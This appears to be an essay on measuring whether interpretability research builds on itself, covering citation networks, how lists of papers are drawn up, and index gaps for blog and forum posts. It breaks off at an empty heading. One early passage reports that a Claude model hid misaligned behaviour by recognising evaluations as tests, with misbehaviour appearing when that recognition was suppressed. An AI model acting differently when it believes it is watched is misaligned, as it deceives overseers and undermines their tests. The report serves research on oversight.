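# Measuring whether interpretability research builds on itself: citations, code reuse and artifact dependencies

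## What it would mean for interpretability to build on itself

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains the behaviour or the inner workings of trained models. Developers choose how a neural network will learn, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, and the developers cannot tell from those weights how the finished network translates French or writes software. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that studies the computations inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the roots of mechanistic interpretability to the 1980s and earlier, but dates modern work from about 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the layers of an image classifier had learned to detect.

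When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations to test whether they contain particular information, such as the length of the sentence. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs, to shift its behaviour in a chosen way.

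A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to explain a network neuron by neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction represents one concept, or feature. They can release the dictionary for others to load.

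A circuit is a set of components inside the model, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. In the induction circuit, one component records at each position of a text which item came just before. When the text is A B C A B, a later component finds the position where the recorded item is B. That position holds C, so the component predicts C.

### The dispute

Researchers disagree about whether all this amounts to a growing body of knowledge. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), the sceptics Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reviewed a series of methods, ending with sparse autoencoders, and wrote that of the findings "none have stood the test of time". Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that matter most to a decision, barely changed when experimenters filled layers of the model with random values. A neuron in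 the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to a different kind when researchers switched datasets. In Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, researchers spent months identifying a group of components for one task, but the components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

Criticism from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team is harder to dismiss as hostile. In late 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging each new design by how closely it reconstructed the model's activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but the team could not say how much the improvement mattered, and the results were often poor on tasks with checkable answers.

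Writing for the team in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, because it had become good at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite the effort the field had put into them. The team proposes judging research by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a distant goal. It still credits the field with "genuine partial progress" and values dictionaries as a way of finding things nobody was looking for.

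Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* by comparing recent circuits with one published in 2022. The 2022 circuit was for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence about two people with the right name. It included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left whole layers of the model unexplained. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a somewhat stricter test of whether the circuit produces the behaviour. Gao concedes that the new circuits come from models the team trained from scratch to be easy to read, while the old one came from an existing model. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the standard for a circuit has risen since 2022, but weaker evidence that anyone understands the original model better.

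Shared tools are the other evidence that interpretability builds on itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the field's history as a series of methods, each addressing a limitation of the one before. It singles out TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers record and replace a model's activations as it runs. Neel Nanda, whose team wrote the DeepMind post, originally developed the library.

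Both camps might recognise the account in Lee Sharkey's 2025 post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, which divides the work into waves. The first, from about 2012 to 2021, looked for meaning in single neurons and stalled because some neurons respond to many things at once. The second began in 2022 with a study of superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, and sparse autoencoders became its main tool. By 2025 that wave had problems too, including the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. On this account, methods do replace one another, and each wave starts from the problem that stopped the previous one. Sharkey also has a stake in this account, as a developer of a candidate for the third wave.

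The dispute is hard to settle within the field because researchers agree little on how to evaluate methods. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers score sparse autoencoders on reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits on how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering on how far behaviour shifts, although all three can be used to steer a model. They argue that the field needs common protocols to mature "from a collection of promising techniques into a cumulative scientific discipline". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none passes on all three. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points to some common tests that do exist, including MIB, which gave researchers a way to compare methods for locating circuits, and AxBench, where prompting and fine-tuning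 often beat interpretability methods at steering. When researchers skip such tests, an outsider cannot tell whether a new method replaced an old one because it worked better or because it was newer.

None of these writers used counts to settle the question. Hendrycks and Hiscott chose methods that had run into problems. They left out probing, which dates from about 2015 and is still on the DeepMind team's list of first things to try. Hendrycks also works on representation engineering, the rival approach that their essay recommends. Gao's main evidence is a result from Gao's own team.

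### What cumulativeness is

A field is cumulative to the extent that its later work depends on, corrects or extends its earlier work. Several other good qualities are easy to mistake for cumulativeness.

Growth in the number of papers does not show that interpretability research builds on itself. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted 90 interpretability and analysis papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on language processing, but a field can grow that fast even if every paper starts from scratch. Citation counts do not show it either. The same paper calculated that a randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen paper on machine translation, but that figure does not measure how the citing papers used the work.

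Usefulness to other fields is real influence, but it doesn't show that interpretability builds on itself. Most citations to the interpretability papers in that study came from outside interpretability. That is a fair answer to people who call the work useless, but a field could influence others for years while its own researchers ignored one another's work, and the researchers whom Mosbach and colleagues surveyed did name unification among the things they found missing. Borrowing from another field isn't accumulation either. Sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, came from computational neuroscience in the 1990s. Interpretability begins to build on itself when a second interpretability paper improves on the first one's use of that idea.

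A literature can be highly cumulative and still wrong, because researchers can build on a false positive as diligently as on a fact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares interpretability's situation with the replication crisis in psychology, where questionable research practices had produced false positives on a large scale. It is also possible for a result to be correct but add nothing to the field's cumulativeness, because nobody builds on it.

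### Four kinds that leave traces

The definition covers four kinds of behaviour, and each leaves traces that an outsider can look for.

Later work can use earlier ideas. A new method that starts from a defect other people had documented in an old one would be evidence of this. For example, researchers found that sparse autoencoders tend to understate how strongly a feature is active, a fault known as shrinkage, and Sharkey cites four papers from 2024 that tried to address anomalies of this sort. It would count as evidence against if an old idea returned under a new name, with no reference to its first appearance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports this complaint from language-processing researchers, who accused the mechanistic camp of "rediscovering" methods that their own field had long since refined. Researchers who do not read each other's work will reinvent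 things, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a critical divide between communities behind the word "mechanistic".

Later work can also reuse artifacts, meaning released research products other than papers, such as code, datasets, model weights and trained dictionaries. If a group with no tie to a dictionary's makers loaded it and published a result that depends on it, that would be evidence that interpretability builds on itself. It would be evidence against this if group after group trained a new dictionary for a model that already had a suitable one. Such retraining wastes computing time, but the larger problem is that it can make results harder to combine. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the known failings of sparse autoencoders, meaning that two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can yield different features.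 Two papers that each rely on a private dictionary may therefore describe different objects, so a third author cannot simply add their results together.

Building on earlier work can also mean correcting its errors, which both camps tend to misread. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Dashiell Stander and colleagues in 2024 gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network, and both papers had passed peer review. A third paper then showed that each was partly right and that differences in experimental method had made the two impossible to compare directly. Later papers that adopt the reconciled account are evidence that the field builds on itself, while those that still cite either original as settled are evidence against it. Lan and colleagues give a reason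 to expect some of the latter: critiques and failed reproductions often appear in chat servers and social media threads, where a reader of the original paper will not see them.

Correction also complicates the argument from turnover. If researchers drop a method because a test exposed its faults, and later researchers use what the test showed to design new methods, the field has learned something, even though a graph of the old method's use would show only a rise and a fall. The DeepMind team's retreat from sparse autoencoders seems to be an example, since the team published its reasons. A method that fades without anyone having tested it better fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint, but counts of abandoned methods don't distinguish between the two cases.

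Finally, later work can extend findings that someone has confirmed. The favourable observation is a successful retest followed by another paper that takes the finding as given and adds to it. Induction heads come close to this. Nelson Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit in a small two-layer model in 2021. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported on the circuit's role in a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Researchers later froze selected activations during training to find out why the circuit appears so suddenly. The unfavourable observation is a series of papers extending a finding that nobody has retested, or that failed a retest.

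These four need separate measurements because a field can score high on one and low on another. For example, researchers across a field might load the same flawed dictionary for years, which would score high on reuse but low on correction.

### References, dependencies and replications

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of network. One is the citation network, in which each paper is a point with an arrow to every work in its reference list. The arrows leaving a paper are its references, which are fixed at publication, and the arrows arriving at it are its citations, which can keep accumulating. Mosbach and colleagues built a citation network of 185,384 papers by taking every ACL and EMNLP paper from 2018 to 2023 and fetching each one's references and citations from the index Semantic Scholar. An arrow records only that one paper cites another, not whether the citing researchers relied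 on the work, disputed it, or mentioned it in passing.

A dependency is a stricter kind of link, in which one piece of software or trained artifact needs another to work, or needed it to be made. An analysis script that calls TransformerLens stops running without it, and a dictionary is meaningless without the model whose activations it decomposes. Dependencies chain, so a fault in one library can affect projects whose developers have never heard of it. Dependencies are firmer evidence of use than citations, which can be added out of politeness, but they don't capture the ideas that one project takes from another.

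A replication tests a published finding again, by the same or different methods, and may succeed or fail. The weakest test is to rerun the original code on the original model. Trying the claim on other prompts or in another model is a stronger test. Researchers who extend a finding assume it is true and build on it, so their success is at best indirect support for the finding.

The first step in measuring all this is to decide which papers count as interpretability, since every later percentage depends on that list. The second is to add the work that citation indexes miss; Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that much mechanistic work had come out on blogs and forums and was absent from research databases. Once the citation network is as complete as it can be, one can score papers by whether the papers citing them also cite their predecessors, separate citations that build on a work from those that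 only mention it, and link the building-on citations into lines of descent. Trained artifacts and software libraries need separate counts of who uses them and who maintains them. The next step is to count replications and the extensions that follow them. All these figures then need a baseline from other parts of machine learning, including benchmark-driven fields, where most papers report scores on shared tasks, because a rate of reuse is only high or low compared with another field's. The last step is to combine the measures into a single test.

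## Deciding which papers count as interpretability

Suppose a 2025 paper on sparse autoencoders cites a 2019 paper that used probes to look for grammar in BERT. If both papers are on the list of interpretability research, the citation is a small piece of evidence that the field builds on itself. If the list includes only mechanistic work, the same citation points outside the field and counts as evidence against this. People have compiled such lists in four ways: searching for keywords, using conferences' track labels for submissions, classifying abstracts with a trained classifier or a language model, and following citations outward from a set of seed papers.

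### Searching by keyword

Searching for mechanistic work by name brings in unrelated papers and misses relevant ones. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka tried it in three databases in spring 2025. In PubMed, which covers medicine, most of the results were about mechanistic explanations of disease, such as a study of glioblastoma, a brain tumour. Biologists, physicists and engineers all study mechanisms, and some of them also use machine learning. In Web of Science the results were accurate, but the phrase returned only 23 publications for 2024, compared with 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". Many researchers do mechanistic work without knowing the name, or use methods that are older than the name, such as probing.

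Authors' own keywords are hard to count because authors write the same term in different ways. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists the most common keywords at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. "Large Language Models" appears 1,053 times, "LLM" 726, "Large Language Model" 459, "large language models" 382 and "LLMs" 329. Anyone who counts only the first spelling gets about a third of the uses. Adding the five totals would count some papers twice, because an author can list both "LLM" and "Large Language Models".

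In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) collected 80,814 main-track papers from five conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) for 2017 to 2025. They extracted topic labels from the titles and any author keywords, and mapped variants to a controlled vocabulary. The number of papers labeled mechanistic interpretability rose from 13 in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, at three of the five conferences. These counts exclude papers labeled only "interpretability", which is a separate label. They also exclude workshops, where new topics often appear first.

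The conferences grew by less than 40% between 2024 and 2025, too little to explain a near-quadrupling. But some of the rise may come from authors using a newly popular name for work they would once have called something else, and counting keywords doesn't separate this relabeling from an increase in research.

One remedy is to search broadly and filter afterwards. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, ran more than a hundred queries on Semantic Scholar and kept papers whose title or abstract had at least one language-processing keyword and one interpretability keyword. The interpretability keywords included common words such as "understanding" and "transparent", and 14,676 papers passed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then classified each paper three times from its title and abstract, and the majority vote determined whether it stayed. This removed about six of every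 seven papers, leaving 2,009.

### Track labels, machine readers and seed papers

One advantage of track labels is that authors pick a track when they submit, so the label records what they thought their paper was about. The ACL and EMNLP conferences have had an interpretability track since 2020. Track names changed so much over the years that Mosbach and colleagues had to sort them by hand into 27 categories. For example, they counted EMNLP 2023's track on "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as interpretability. They ended up with 477 interpretability papers. But each paper gets only one track, so a study of how a model represents gender might be filed under ethics. Labels also differ between conferences. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, lists 84 primary areas for the accepted papers of ICML 2026.

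A language model can apply one definition of interpretability to papers from every conference. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 tracker of safety papers, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract. The papers were accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model put 2,328 of them in the AI safety class and 657 of those under interpretability, the largest of 17 subdomains. Explainable AI went into a different class, together with truthfulness and reliability, so the 657 probably exclude papers that explain a classifier's decisions without addressing safety. The tracker calls this boundary "inherently fuzzy" and publishes its rubric and the model's reasoning for each paper, but it doesn't report how often the model was wrong.

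The last method starts from papers that everyone agrees on. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* began with about 350 seed papers, collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and kept the 3,000 or so that Claude confidently judged to be about safety. It acknowledges that the resulting database leans towards the seed papers. A commenter noticed that the database had nothing from Distill, the online journal that published the first work on circuits.

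A worse fault of this method is that it biases a test of cumulativeness, because every paper admitted through the citation rule must cite at least three papers in the field. A researcher who measures how often papers in the field cite one another is therefore partly measuring the entry rule. The rule also excludes papers that cite no earlier work in the field, which are the ones a sceptic would point to.

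### Why the counts differ

*Mechanist* (2026) has the largest count, with a knowledge graph of about 13,000 studies under a taxonomy of mechanistic interpretability. Most of the studies come from the open index OpenAlex, and some come from research blogs. The graph is for retrieval, where an irrelevant paper does the user little harm, so it makes sense to include borderline papers.

| Source | Method | What counts | Where and when | Papers |
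|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Phrase search | "Mechanistic interpretability" | Web of Science, 2024 | 23 |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Keyword labels | Mechanistic interpretability | Five conferences, 2025 | 100 |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Track labels | Interpretability and analysis | ACL and EMNLP, 2020–2023 | 477 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Language model | Safety-related interpretability | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | 657 |
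| Calderon and Reichart | Keywords, then language model | Any interpretability method applied to text | Semantic Scholar, 2015–2024 | 2,009 |
| *Mechanist* | Selection from an index, plus blogs | Mechanistic interpretability, by taxonomy | Mainly OpenAlex | about 13,000 |

The 657 and the 100 differ partly because the first covers eight years and the second only one. The tracker has 744 safety papers for 2025, and if interpretability made up its usual 28%, about 210 of them were interpretability papers. That is still about twice Khanbayov and Kurban's count. They searched more conferences than the tracker did, so the remaining gap must come from the definition and method, not the choice of venues. The tracker includes any interpretability paper that bears on safety, while the keyword label depends on a paper's wording.

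The definition of interpretability matters just as much within a single list. Of the 2,009 papers that Calderon and Reichart kept, the model classed only 176 as mechanistic. Another 299 were about explanations that a language model writes in plain words, including its chain of thought, and 80 were about adversarial attacks, inputs designed to make a model fail. Their prompt also accepted any paper that merely used an interpretability method, so a medical study that ran an off-the-shelf tool on its classifier could qualify. These broad criteria suit a survey of who uses interpretability. A list for measuring whether the field builds on itself should be stricter and leave out papers like the medical study, which use interpretability methods without contributing to the field.

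### What wrong labels do to a citation measure

Precision and recall describe the quality of a list of interpretability papers. Precision is the share of papers on the list that are interpretability papers, and recall is the share of all interpretability papers that the list includes. Low precision and low recall distort citation measures in different ways. One such measure is the within-field share, the fraction of all citations to papers on the list that come from other papers on the list.

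Take a field of 800 interpretability papers that receive ten citations each, 8,000 in total. Of these, 3,200 come from other papers among the 800, so the true within-field share is 40%. Now a careless search adds 200 papers from other fields, and a fifth of the list is wrong. The strays also receive ten citations each, but only 200 of their 2,000 come from papers on the list. The strays cite the genuine papers 100 times, and those citations, which used to count as coming from outside, now count as coming from inside. The measured share is

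(3,200 + 100 + 200) / 10,000 = 35%.

So the share usually falls, because papers from other fields get most of their citations from outside interpretability. This makes the field look less cumulative than it is. The share can also rise if the wrongly included papers often cite one another. Suppose all 200 are about modelling tumours, no citations pass between them and the interpretability papers, and 1,200 of their 2,000 citations come from one another. The measured share is then (3,200 + 1,200) / 10,000, or 44%, and the field looks more cumulative than it is.

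In both cases the result is a weighted average of the share for genuine papers and the share for wrongly included ones. The wrongly included papers are weighted by their portion of the citations, which can be much larger than their portion of the papers. In Calderon and Reichart's data, papers on adversarial attacks were 5% of the language-processing papers but had about 13% of the citations. If those papers are considered wrongly included, a small error in the list becomes a sizeable error in the measure.

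Missing papers can distort the measured share more than wrongly included ones. Suppose the search finds a random half of the 800 interpretability papers and includes no others. Those 400 papers receive 4,000 citations, of which 1,600 come from interpretability papers. Half of the citing papers are missing from the list, so only 800 citations count as internal, and the measured share is 20% instead of 40%. When omissions are random, the measured share equals the true share multiplied by the recall. The classifier that Mosbach and colleagues trained had 42% recall, which would reduce a true share of 40% to about 17%. They guarded against this by recounting only among ACL and EMNLP papers, for which they had the conferences' own labels. In that recount, 846 of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, or 37.1%, came from other interpretability papers.

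Omissions are seldom random, so dividing the measured share by the recall usually won't correct it. A list based on the label "mechanistic interpretability" will miss older papers more often than new ones, because few authors used the label before 2023. Citations from 2025 papers to their unlabelled predecessors then count as citations outside the field, and the field seems to have had little earlier work to build on. This error favours the sceptics, while a list grown from seed papers favours their opponents, so either side could support its case through its choice of list and still report every number accurately.

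### Drawing up the list

Writing the definition down before counting any papers helps keep judgements from drifting. One compiler of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a hand-built list of work on the safety of transformative AI, later wrote that they would probably leave out a borderline entry they had included. ETO's *How we define AI safety*, from a Georgetown University project that tracks research, shows the level of detail required. It even defines "research", as including commentary and review papers.

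Interpretability needs a broad definition that covers the whole field and a narrow one that covers only mechanistic work, with a separate list of papers for each. Sawant and Krejčí's review is a good starting point for the narrow list. It includes work on circuits, sparse autoencoders and steering, and excludes editorials and methods that treat the model as a black box. It also excludes "outdated works" that are not relevant to the field's foundations or recent methods. That is reasonable for a review, but the narrow list has to include those works, because we can't test whether each wave of methods replaces the last without the methods that people abandoned.

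Candidate papers should come from a wide keyword search, the interpretability tracks, and citations from seed papers. A language model can then apply the written definitions to every candidate. Recording how each paper was found lets a researcher drop the papers found only through citations and see whether the results change.

The next step is to have two people independently label a random sample that includes papers the model rejected, without seeing the model's answers. Calderon and Reichart checked 100 papers and found that 96% of those the model had kept were relevant. That is high precision, but they didn't estimate recall. Suppose someone read 200 of the 12,667 papers that their model rejected and found four relevant ones (an invented result). That rate of 2% would mean about 250 missed papers and a recall of about 88%. With only four hits, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere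 from 75% to 95%, so a rejected set this large needs a larger sample.

Even that figure doesn't account for papers that the search never retrieved. A reader can find papers that don't belong by checking the list, but noticing missing ones requires knowledge of the field. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorted papers with GPT-4o and corrected the categories by hand, but a reader still had to point out that it had missed mechanistic interpretability papers from Google DeepMind. A more systematic check is to take a set of papers from an independent source, such as a university course's reading list, and count how many are in the pool.

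Every result should then appear twice, once for each list, next to that list's precision and recall. The two sets of figures will differ simply because, for any paper on both lists, switching to the narrow one can turn internal citations into external ones but never the reverse. It is more useful to compare what the papers on the narrow list cite. If many of their references are to papers found only on the broad list, mechanistic researchers are drawing on older interpretability work. If they mostly cite general machine learning instead, that supports the complaint that mechanistic researchers have been rediscovering what others already knew.

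## Recovering blog posts, forum posts and research threads that citation indexes miss

A list of works drawn only from databases and conference proceedings leaves out much of what interpretability researchers read. Some of the field's central works are informal literature, meaning research published as blog posts, forum posts or web threads. If a 2026 paper builds on one of these works and the citation index has no record of it, the link is missing from the data and the field looks less cumulative than it is.

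### Why researchers publish on the web

Distill, the online journal behind the first work on circuits, operated from 2016 to 2021. Its articles had interactive diagrams, which a PDF can't contain. Volunteers ran it, and on some early articles they spent more than 50 hours helping the authors. When Distill (2021) announced its hiatus, the editors described their burnout and argued that most such articles would do better as self-published web pages, which can come out faster.

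Anthropic's interpretability team publishes most of its research on a website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team writes on the home page that it would previously have submitted to Distill. The site also has short notes on work in progress, and the team warns in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that some of them will never become papers.

Other researchers post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, because posting is quicker than writing a paper. One Alignment Forum user logged 89 hours turning a post into a paper and thought the true total was closer to 150.

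In the best-known count of this literature, *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv and 49 Distill articles. The three-to-one ratio of posts to arXiv papers is weak evidence about interpretability today, because it is four years old, covers all of alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) and depends on how thoroughly the team searched arXiv. They noticed that their arXiv papers dropped off after 2019 while the posts kept increasing, suspected a gap in their collection, and trained a classifier to find more. The classifier added 4,621 papers, which would make arXiv the larger source. But many of these may not belong, because the classifier would score an alignment paper above another paper that alignment papers cite only about 75% of the time.

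Kirchner and colleagues also found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Most interpretability research consists of experiments on models, so forum posts probably make up a smaller share of it than of alignment research as a whole.

### How an index loses a reference

OpenAlex is a free citation index with about 271 million works in its standard version. When it creates a record for a paper, it keeps a reference only if it also has a record of the cited work. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, contrast this with the commercial indexes Web of Science and Scopus, which keep references to unindexed works as secondary entries. A researcher can't search for those works there, but can still see that someone cited them.

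*Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert and colleagues, 2024) examined 16.8 million publications that all three indexes contain. OpenAlex had 586 million references for them, against 725 million in Web of Science and 727 million in Scopus. The three indexes had similar numbers of references per paper to works they had indexed, so most of the gap probably consists of references to works outside the index.

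Suppose a paper has 30 references, of which 12 are to interpretability papers, 5 to interpretability posts and 13 to other machine learning work. Interpretability then makes up 17 of the 30 references, or 57%. If the index drops the five posts, the share falls to 12 of 25, or 48%. The loss is likely to be worst for mechanistic papers, because so much mechanistic work came out on blogs and forums. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (2025) warns that missing references also distort the CD index, a measure of how disruptive a paper is.

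An index that lacks a post also lacks the references in that post. For example, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a web page by the research company Goodfire, reports the company's replication of a method from the Transformer Circuits Thread. The original is also a web page, and an index with neither page would have no record that anyone had retested the method.

OpenAlex can index both a paper and a work it cites but still omit the citation. Borrego and Urbano checked one article with nine references and found only five in its OpenAlex record, although OpenAlex had indexed the other four works too. They also found that 64% of OpenAlex's records have no references. Some of those records are library guides and other material that may never have had any, but *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* (2026) found that many articles lack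 theirs too. Missing references were more common among articles from less prestigious institutions and lower-impact journals. A correction that assumes OpenAlex loses the same fraction of every paper's references would therefore be wrong.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) collected papers in several areas of AI and found that every index it tried lagged on recent preprints. Interpretability is growing quickly, so the missing recent papers could be a large part of its literature.

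### One work, several records

An index can also split a work's citations between two records. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread in May 2024. It showed that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model much larger than those in earlier studies. The arXiv copy appeared in May 2026, so for two years other researchers could cite only the web version.

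Researchers often cite the web version of a work even when an arXiv copy exists. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) cites four works as pages on the Thread, including *Toy Models of Superposition*, which has been on arXiv since 2022.

The database of AI safety papers that grew from about 350 seed papers shows how this affects a search. In the comments on LessWrong, a former member of Anthropic's team suggested adding the Thread. The database's compiler replied that most of the Thread's papers had arXiv copies and were already included, but two were missing. The commenter had overlooked the arXiv copies because they had almost no citations. The papers are among the best known in the field, so their citations had probably gone to the web versions.

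In a biology example from Borrego and Urbano, OpenAlex has two records for the same *Nature* article. One lists 3,729 citations, and the other, from the medical database PubMed, lists 66,550. The journal's website shows 3,473.

To fix some of these faults, OpenAlex began extracting references from the full text of PDFs and matching references that lack a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a document, according to its *2024 in Review*. Distill's articles have DOIs, but forum posts generally have only a web address. OpenAlex (2025) then announced a rewrite that added 190 million works, including datasets and software. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared snapshots from before and after the rewrite and found 15% more references for journal articles from IEEE, a large engineering publisher. Over the same period, the number of records with a conference as their main source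 fell by 42%, which matters for a field that publishes mostly at conferences. Anyone measuring a trend should therefore take every year's data from a single snapshot, to avoid mistaking changes in the index for changes in the field.

OpenAlex's rewrite doesn't solve the problem of informal literature. When Borrego and Urbano ran their queries in late November 2025, the new records were already available, but OpenAlex still discarded references to works it hadn't indexed.

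### Rebuilding the links

The first step is to collect everything on Distill and the Thread, blog posts from research groups, and LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts with interpretability tags. The same written definitions should apply to these informal works as to papers. The open Alignment Research Dataset is a starting point, though its maintainer wrote in 2026 that the public copy was out of date and that the code didn't yet collect comments, which can include critiques.

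The next step is to extract the reference list from the full text of every paper, instead of taking it from an index. A program then matches each reference to a work, either by splitting it into author, title and year and comparing each part, or by using the whole reference as a search query and checking the results. Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, tested both approaches on 2,000 references in *reference matching for real this time*. The best search method found more of the true links (94.56%, compared with 86.85% for splitting), but a slightly smaller share of the links it reported were correct (98.09%, compared with 98.95%). Both methods will probably do worse on references to posts, which often lack the details that identify a journal article.

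Web addresses help identify these posts, but many references don't include one. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* gives addresses for some of its Thread references and only a title and the site's name for others, so the program also has to match titles. It has to standardize addresses too. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) has an address that begins with "Https", which a program looking for an exact match to "https" would miss. A single Alignment Forum post can also have different addresses on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

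Citation records for Anthropic's updates need to keep the part of a web address that points to a section of a page, which programs often remove. The April 2024 page of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* has at least nine items by different people, including a hiring notice, an essay on an outdated theory of heat and a recipe for training sparse autoencoders. Each item needs its own record, or a citation of the recipe will look like a citation of the essay. The reverse problem comes up when researchers cite a whole collection. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* cites Distill's entire series on circuits, and it would be wrong to count that as a citation of every article in the series.

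The next step is to merge versions of the same work. Two records with the same title and overlapping authors are probably the same work, and the merged record should take the earlier date. Its citations are the papers that cite either version, with each paper counted once. As an invented example, suppose 400 papers cite the web version of a study and 60 cite the arXiv copy, including 10 that cite both. The merged record has 450 citations, while the arXiv record alone has 60.

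If researchers post a preliminary result and publish a much fuller paper a year later, the post and paper should stay separate, because the paper extends the post and merging them would erase that step. A post that only announces someone else's work should count as a pointer to that work, not as a second piece of research. For example, GreaterWrong's page *transformer circuits* lists a 2022 LessWrong post about an Anthropic study of a new kind of neuron, with a link to the study on the Thread.

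The last step is to add links between posts. Posts often have hyperlinks in the text instead of a reference list, and many of these lead to definitions, news stories or jokes. Keeping only the links to works on the interpretability list removes most of the irrelevant ones. To check the whole procedure, someone can read the reference lists of 50 randomly chosen papers and count the references to informal works that the program missed.

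### Estimating what is still missing

That check can't detect posts that nobody collected. Biologists counting the fish in a lake face a similar problem, and they use a method called capture-recapture that also works for documents. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 60% of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about 60% of all the fish in the lake.

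Suppose one search goes through the reference lists of papers and finds 300 informal works. A second search uses tags on the forums and the contents pages of research sites, and finds 240. The two have 180 works in common. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The second search found 180 of the first search's 300 works, or 60%. If it found 60% of everything, the total is 240 / 0.6 = 400. In general, the estimate is

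total = (works in first search × works in second search) / works in both.

Together the two searches found 300 + 240 − 180 = 360 different works, so about 40 of the estimated 400 are still missing. Chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 380 to 420.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, so that a work found by one is no more likely than any other to turn up in the other. That is unlikely to hold here. Papers cite famous posts more often, and forum users are also more likely to have tagged them. The same search results could have come from a much larger literature:

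| Kind of work | True number | First search | Second search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 200 | 180 | 180 | 162 |
| Obscure | 400 | 120 | 60 | 18 |
| Total | 600 | 300 | 240 | 180 |

The searches return the same totals as before, but they now miss 240 works instead of 40. Both easily find the well-known works, so their large overlap makes them look more thorough than they are.

Estimating each group separately partly corrects this. For the well-known works, 180 × 180 / 162 gives 200, and for the obscure ones, 120 × 60 / 18 gives 400, which add up to the true total of 600. Real works won't divide so neatly, but a researcher can group them by site, year and number of reader votes. Even then, neither search can find deleted posts or privately shared documents, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

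Evidence from a related field suggests that this danger is real. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine-learning models, searched arXiv and DBLP, an index of computer science publications. The search returned 126,244 records but missed about one in seven of the papers already known to be relevant. Many of the missing papers were foundational works whose abstracts didn't use the vocabulary of language models, and others didn't use the field's standard terms. Two keyword searches would tend to miss the same papers, and capture-recapture would then underestimate how many are missing. It is safer to pair searches that work differently, such as one that follows references and one that goes through websites page by page.

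### Whether unreviewed posts should count

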